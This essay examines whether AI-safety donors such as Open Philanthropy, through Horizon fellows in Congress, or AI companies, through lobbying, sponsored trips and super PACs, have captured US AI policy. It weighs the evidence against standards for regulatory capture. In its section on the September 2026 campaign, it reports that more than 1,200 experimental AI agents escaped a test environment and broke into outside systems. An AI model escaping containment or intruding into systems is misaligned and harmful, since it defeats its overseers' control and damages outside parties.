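The most prominent example was Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican whose Senate office hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, according to the newspaper, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority over foreign buyers for the most advanced chips. Senators added it to their version of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final law that December. Banks's office had worked with the office of Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China while the fellow was there and before it drafted the act.

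The newspaper asked Banks's office whether the fellow had helped shape the bill, and the office did not respond. The article also did not establish that the fellow still worked there when the office wrote the bill, though the timing makes a role possible. The office could easily have answered, so its silence is a fair reason for suspicion, but Senate offices ignore many questions from reporters.

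Export controls are also an awkward example for opponents of AI regulation. They restrict what chipmakers can sell abroad and place no duties on companies developing AI in the United States. Their supporters include national security hawks in both parties, who want to slow China's military whatever they think about the risk of extinction from AI. Banks could easily have proposed the bill without hearing from anyone at Horizon. Export controls are also meant to hold China back, so the usual complaint that safety rules will make America lose to China does not easily apply to them.

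The AI companies may not have needed the bill, either. Priority for American buyers would help firms that were short of chips, but the newspaper noted that Altman and others had said a lack of chips was not holding American companies back. Nvidia, the company with the clearest stake, stood to lose sales.

Defenders of the counter-capture claim can reasonably answer part of this. The national security case was not entirely independent of Open Philanthropy's money, which funded CSET, CNAS and RAND, and Matheny had told his staff that RAND's analyses informed new export controls. A fellow could also influence a senator who is already hawkish on China by turning the senator's instincts into a workable bill. But congressional fellowships are supposed to provide that kind of technical help, so only the drafts, or someone who was in the room, could show whether a fellow had pushed the bill further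 than Banks wanted.

Horizon repeated to the newspaper that it takes no policy positions and that host organizations direct fellows' work. It added that its fellows and its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. The nine Republican and six Democratic placements in Congress give this some support, as do the fellows at the conservative Heritage Foundation and reported disagreements among fellows over export controls.

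A defender of the claim could reply that a donor might welcome bipartisan placements because they reach more lawmakers, and that a few skeptics do little to change the balance of a group. Both points are fair, but they make the claim hard to test. If placing fellows in nine Republican offices is evidence of reach, and bias would have been the conclusion had all nine been Democratic, no pattern of placements could count against the claim. Horizon's statement about its donors is also hard to check. The newspaper found that millions of dollars had come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts called donor-advised funds. Tax filings list the foundation as the giver, so the public cannot see whose money it was.

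### The campaign of September 2026

The argument became central to national politics after a summer of alarming news about AI. In July 2026, OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. In September, Jacob Coxon's warning after leaving Anthropic spread widely. Amodei and Altman then called for slower AI development, and Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax.

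Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, said the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology, and Sacks, by then a former AI czar, again attacked the Doomer Industrial Complex. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused effective altruists of trying to "strong arm" the military. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, also found that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The officials' quoted remarks were about the movement in general and did not mention Horizon or any fellow.

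Sympathetic outlets added other targets. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared AI safety experts to the "censorship industry", its term for the researchers who tracked disinformation on social media. Its main examples were an AI safety researcher who was a former fellow of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank that tracked disinformation, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and collaborates with RAND. In the Washington Examiner, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied groups that warn about AI to Anthropic's allies, and *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026) portrayed effective altruism as a wealthy movement seeking influence over AI.

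Many writers on the left still agreed with the 2023 critics. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) called the executives' apocalyptic talk a "misdirection play". In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a slowdown because they were quickly using up their money, and urged the government to use existing laws. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) wrote that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced effective altruism to justify its own wealth. These writers distrusted the same rich people as Sacks did, but they did not ask for AI companies to be left alone.

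The administration's version is hard to reconcile with public opinion. Forlini cited a Politico poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and observed that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. Barrett went to a congresswoman's coffee morning in suburban New Jersey, where neighbors asked about data centers and self-improving machines taking over the world. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was the only issue uniting Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders.

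A defender of the claim can reply that a successful campaign would look like this. The poll weakens Adelstein's point from 2025 that ordinary people's worries differ from the donors', and the Inquirer described videos that safety groups had backed, so some of the persuasion is certainly paid for. But the timing fits poorly with money as the main cause. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warning in 2023 and the resignations of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 set off no comparable public backlash, although Open Philanthropy was already spending heavily. By 2026, people were angry about data centers and already distrusted the industry when they heard the warnings.

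### The Stanford Review investigation

On October 29, 2026, the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed attempt to show coordination, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026). Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" to build public support for a government-mandated slowdown. The main evidence was *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 28 open letter in which 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had helped organize the letter. Wang's argument about it is based on these two groups and their funders, and does not involve Horizon.

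Some of the links are strong. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Other links are much weaker. Wang noted that Hedley had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, after FTX had collapsed. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, so that job is poor evidence of a plot to slow it down.

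Wang also pointed to how quickly legislators responded. Two days after the July disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill requiring a kill switch for AI systems, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of an existing bill. Both had received donations from Anthropic. The speed suggests that somebody had prepared, which is normal for legislators and advocacy groups waiting for an event that draws attention to their proposals. It does not show that the 1,300 employees were insincere, and many of them were arguing against their own financial interest because they worked at the companies they were asking the government to slow down.

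### The Bull Moose report and its critics

The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, brought the fellowships back into the argument with *The $43 Billion Machine*. The paper's summary claims that fellowships funded by Coefficient Giving "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and federal agencies, and calls for scrutiny of them. The summary does not name Horizon, but most of the agencies it lists also appear in Bordelon's article.

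About $37.8 billion of the headline figure is money that donors have publicly committed but not yet spent, so it cannot explain any existing policy. The remaining $5.9 billion is several times Weiss-Blatt's estimate for work on AI risk, and much of it presumably went to other causes. According to the summary, 99.8 percent of the network's political donations went to Democrats. That suggests a partisan operation, but Republican offices also chose Horizon fellows, which is evidence against one.

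*The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a post on the Canadian blog Pixel Envy, applied the same method to the accusers. The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees. The New York Post covered the report and quoted the head of Build American AI in support of it, without explaining who funds that group. Build American AI is part of the political operation of Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors include Andreessen's firm and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. A marketing agency working for Build American AI offered influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to warn about Chinese AI.

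## What the evidence says about who has influence

### Horizon's dependence on one donor

In October 2023, neither Levine nor Zwetsloot would say how much of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy. Tax filings show that in its first year, almost certainly all of it came from Open Philanthropy's network. Horizon's 2022 return lists $11,937,990 in contributions. The public copy omits the donors' names, but it includes a calculation that charities make to show how broad their support is. Each donor's gifts count as public support only up to 2 percent of the total, or $238,760. Horizon reported $11,599,230 above that limit. If one donor gave all of it, the gift was the sum of those two figures, $11,837,990. Grantable, a database built from tax filings, lists a Good Ventures grant of exactly that amount. The remaining $100,000 matches a grant from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

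Grantable and the Washington Examiner both date the Good Ventures grant to 2023, but Horizon already had the money at the end of 2022. Horizon's finances looked different over the next two years, according to its Grantable profile and the charity database Cause IQ.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Assets at year end | Largest sources on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.9 million | $0.2 million | $11.8 million | Good Ventures, $11.8 million |
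| 2023 | $3.9 million | $4.2 million | $11.9 million | Guardian of Angels Foundation, $125,000 |
| 2024 | About $12.6 million | $5.2 million | $20.0 million | National Philanthropic Trust, $7.5 million; Vanguard Charitable, $3.4 million |

Horizon spent about $9.7 million over the three years, so the first Good Ventures grant alone could have paid for all of it. The later money is much harder to trace. Grantable identifies the source of only $140,000 of the 2023 contributions. In 2024, about 87 percent of contributions came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which both sponsor donor-advised funds. The original donors could be new supporters or Moskovitz and Tuna.

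Grantable counts $30.1 million in grants for the three years, with 39 percent from Good Ventures and 58 percent from three sponsors of donor-advised funds. Those percentages are unreliable because the total exceeds Horizon's revenue of $29.4 million. The error probably comes from a $6.5 million grant from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, dated 2022. Good Ventures and the Action Fund already account for all of that year's contributions, and the grant is larger than the unexplained money from 2023 and 2024.

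Horizon's own totals are a better guide. Open Philanthropy's network gave at least 42 percent of the $28.4 million that Horizon raised from 2022 to 2024. Other donors who gave directly and under their own names supplied less than $500,000, so the network's share could be anywhere from 42 percent to nearly all.

Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to a 2026 profile by fundsforNGOs, a directory for charities. That fits the filings, which list no operating companies as donors. But the rule allows money from people who made their fortunes from technology companies or still own shares in them, such as Moskovitz.

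By the end of 2024 Horizon had almost four years' spending in reserve, so it could afford to turn down a donor who made demands. Its board had also changed since 2022, when it consisted of the two co-founders and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board. The 2024 filing lists four unpaid board members, and Toner is not among them.

### Fellows and trips paid for by companies

Seven weeks after the Horizon article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AI companies were also helping to pay for congressional staff. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) had placed six AI fellows in the Senate that October. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the money. The fellows worked for the Banking Committee and for five senators, including Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon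 fellows.

The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Mundie suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July 2023, then wrote to friends, many of whom ran the companies, to ask for money. AAAS had the program running within about two months. Mundie said that he acted on his own initiative and that lawmakers needed to hear from people who build the technology.

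AAAS said the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where fellows worked. This is almost exactly Horizon's defense, and anyone who rejects it for Open Philanthropy should also reject it for Microsoft. Stretton called both arrangements conflicts of interest, and asked readers to imagine Bank of America or Chase paying staff on the Banking Committee. The AAAS arrangement fits the Senate's rule better than Horizon's does, since the rule refers to the "company or industry" that provides the money. But the companies paid for about a third of a six-person program, while Open Philanthropy's network had supplied all of Horizon's initial funding.

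Levine and Zwetsloot had cited the AAAS and TechCongress programs as evidence that Horizon's model was ordinary. It is ordinary, but Horizon has also helped fund both programs. Horizon gave AAAS $150,000 to help launch its AI fellowships, and Impala, another grants database, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. TechCongress stopped taking corporate money and avoids fellowships that specialize in one technology. Its founder told Bordelon that an applicant who wants to work only on AI is "a red flag."

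Companies can also reach staff without paying their salaries. Moore (2025), in *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, described sponsored trips in August 2025 on which staffers attended conferences and toured companies including Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX. The agendas usually didn't include watchdog groups. In May 2026, a nonprofit tied to a trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings. Shaw (2026), in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*, reported that the group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two Democrats who co-chair their party's AI task force.

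Four days after the aides came home, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law. It would bar states from passing new AI rules for three years, which the industry wanted. But it would also require large developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year, while the industry had lobbied for voluntary standards. A draft that long takes more than four days to write, so the trip is unlikely to explain it. The trip is evidence of access at a useful moment, and a list of Horizon fellows is similar evidence.

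### Lobbying and election money

Technology companies' lobbying spending still far exceeds Horizon's budget. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent $20 million on federal lobbying from January to March 2026, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than Horizon's budget for all of 2024 (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* also found a spike in lobbying spending that quarter, as the industry faced criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation.

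Companies that focus on AI still spend less on lobbying than the older tech giants, but they are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Google spent about $6.5 million, Microsoft about $5 million, Anthropic $3.53 million and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Anthropic had nearly tripled its spending. In the second quarter it spent more than Nvidia, according to Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

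These figures overstate the companies' advantage on AI policy. Google and Microsoft also lobby on many other subjects. American tax law penalizes private foundations that lobby, so a donor like Good Ventures funds research and training instead. Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 tax return. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants to RAND totaled more than $15 million, close to what those four companies together spent on lobbying in six months. A full comparison would also have to include the companies' own research grants, fellowships and trips, but neither side discloses enough to make one.

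The aims of election spending are easier to identify. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. Its backers had pledged $100 million. The rival network, Public First, supports candidates who favor regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First's advocacy group.

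The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of election records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). About $21.3 million of it went to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, who had written a state bill to regulate AI, lost. Leading the Future has also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks the disclosure rules.

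Anthropic makes it hard to divide this money into company money and safety money, because it sells AI, lobbies for itself and pays for the election campaign in favor of regulation. If its $20 million counts as company money, AI businesses and their investors are major backers of both networks, and the election was partly a fight within the industry. If it counts as safety money, the safety side has a corporate sponsor that regulation might protect from competitors. Comparisons of "industry" with "safety funders" should therefore report Anthropic separately.

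The side with more money did poorly. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, found that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost that November. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but it had an interest in saying so, and candidates lose for many reasons.

### What became of licensing

The licensing proposal is the best test of whether a fellow changed the law, because it came from a senator with a Horizon fellow. Blumenthal and Hawley had published only a one-page framework, and the proposal never became law. In September 2025 they introduced a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to government testing before release. When Shaw wrote about the Obernolte-Trahan draft in June 2026, Congress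 still had no general framework for regulating AI. That September, a bipartisan group of representatives was still asking House leaders to act (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, 2026).

Altman endorsed licensing in May 2023 at a hearing of Blumenthal's subcommittee. According to TechCongress' *Our impact*, the program's fellows helped organize that hearing and helped draft a House report on technology monopolies. TechCongress has reasons to advertise its successes, but both claims are believable. They suggest that fellows can affect what Congress hears and reads, whoever pays them.

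Senators Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young, three of whom had hosted Horizon fellows, published their roadmap for AI policy in May 2024. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defense and did not propose licensing. It did ask committees to work out when developers should have to test models before release, which the safety network also wanted. If Open Philanthropy had captured these offices, the roadmap gave it only modest gains.

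The network's best-documented success was short-lived. RAND staff helped to draft a reporting requirement in President Biden's executive order on AI, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Fellows as a subsidy

Whether a bill passes or fails doesn't prove how much influence the fellows had. Offices choose their fellows, and an office that already wants to work on AI is more likely to choose an AI expert. Such offices would probably produce more AI bills than others even if their fellows had no influence on legislation.

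The political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff described a similar pattern in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006). They wanted to explain why lobbyists spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, which would be a waste if lobbying worked mainly by changing minds or buying votes. They argued that legislators care about more issues than they have time for. A lobbyist supplies information, political intelligence and labor on one of those issues, which makes it easier for a friendly legislator to work on it without changing the legislator's goals. Helping an opponent would be pointless, because the opponent would refuse the help or use it for the other side.

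Suppose a senator's staff spends 100 hours a week on policy, including 10 on AI. A fellow then joins who works 40 hours a week and can work only on AI. The office now spends 50 hours on AI if the other staff keep up their AI work, or 40 if the senator moves their 10 hours to health care. Either way, the office does at least four times as much AI work as before, even though the senator's opinions haven't changed.

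The model supports both sides of the dispute. It is consistent with Horizon's statement that the offices remain in charge, since a donor can have influence without giving secret instructions. But a donor who helps sympathetic senators do more will still get more hearings and better-drafted bills, even though the senators make every decision. The companies behind the AAAS fellowship could benefit in the same way.

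Horizon does not fit the model perfectly. Hall and Deardorff's lobbyists pick their allies and work on their own issue. Horizon lets fellows and offices choose each other, and some of its fellows ended up working on biosecurity or semiconductor manufacturing. A fellow who spends a year in an office also has many chances to change the senator's mind, a possibility the model leaves out.

Most Horizon fellows get several offers, so a study could measure the effect more directly by comparing the bills, hearings and letters of offices that got a fellow with those of offices whose offers were turned down. This would remove much of the difference in the offices' prior interest in AI, but not all of it, because fellows may prefer the offices that are most interested. Horizon probably has the records for such a study. Founders Pledge interviewed fellows and other people in policy for its evaluation,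 but it judged the program by placements and careers and did not measure its effect on legislation.

### Whether either side meets the standard for capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by the Harvard professors Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, argues that people allege capture far too easily. Under the editors' stricter test, anyone who alleges capture should give a defensible account of the public interest and show that policy moved away from it toward a special interest. They should also show that the special interest intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused it. The editors distinguished strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no regulation, from weak capture, which only makes regulation less useful. Like Stigler, they had regulated industries in mind rather than foundations.

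The evidence that the safety funders intended to capture policy is mixed. Open Philanthropy openly wanted to influence AI policy, but capture requires an intent to serve a private interest, and its staff believed they were protecting the public. The Anthropic shares weaken this defense but don't refute it. Whether the policies would harm the public depends on how dangerous advanced AI is. Licensing would reduce competition, which could be justified if it prevented a catastrophe but not if there were little to prevent. The evidence that the funders affected policy is even weaker, since Congress rejected or ignored the most ambitious proposals and Trump revoked the executive order.

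The companies that oppose regulation meet more of the test. They have a clear private interest, and Shaw reported that ITI and its members wanted to override state laws, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary. Carpenter calls capture that works by weakening or removing rules "corrosive capture". Some of these changes could still serve the public, such as by sparing small companies the cost of following 50 sets of rules.

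It is harder to show that the companies caused the lack of a federal law. Congress often fails to pass contested bills, and many members oppose regulation on principle or worry about China. The companies have also suffered clear defeats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and states passed more than 100 AI laws that year. Still, the same amount of influence is likely to achieve more for the companies, because those that want no new federal rules get their way whenever Congress does nothing, while safety funders who want new rules need a bill to pass both chambers.

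Researchers have studied capture by companies more closely than capture by donors. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals too heavily. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine the management of information.

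The study helps explain how influence works but can't settle who has more of it. It records what 17 people believed, and its questions were about industry, so it could not find that foundations were doing the same things. Yet Open Philanthropy also funded researchers and shaped the agenda. The authors were based at Harvard, and Wei has also held a fellowship at RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's largest AI policy grantees. A reader who discounts RAND's testimony because of its donor should discount these findings somewhat too, though the connection is no reason to dismiss them.
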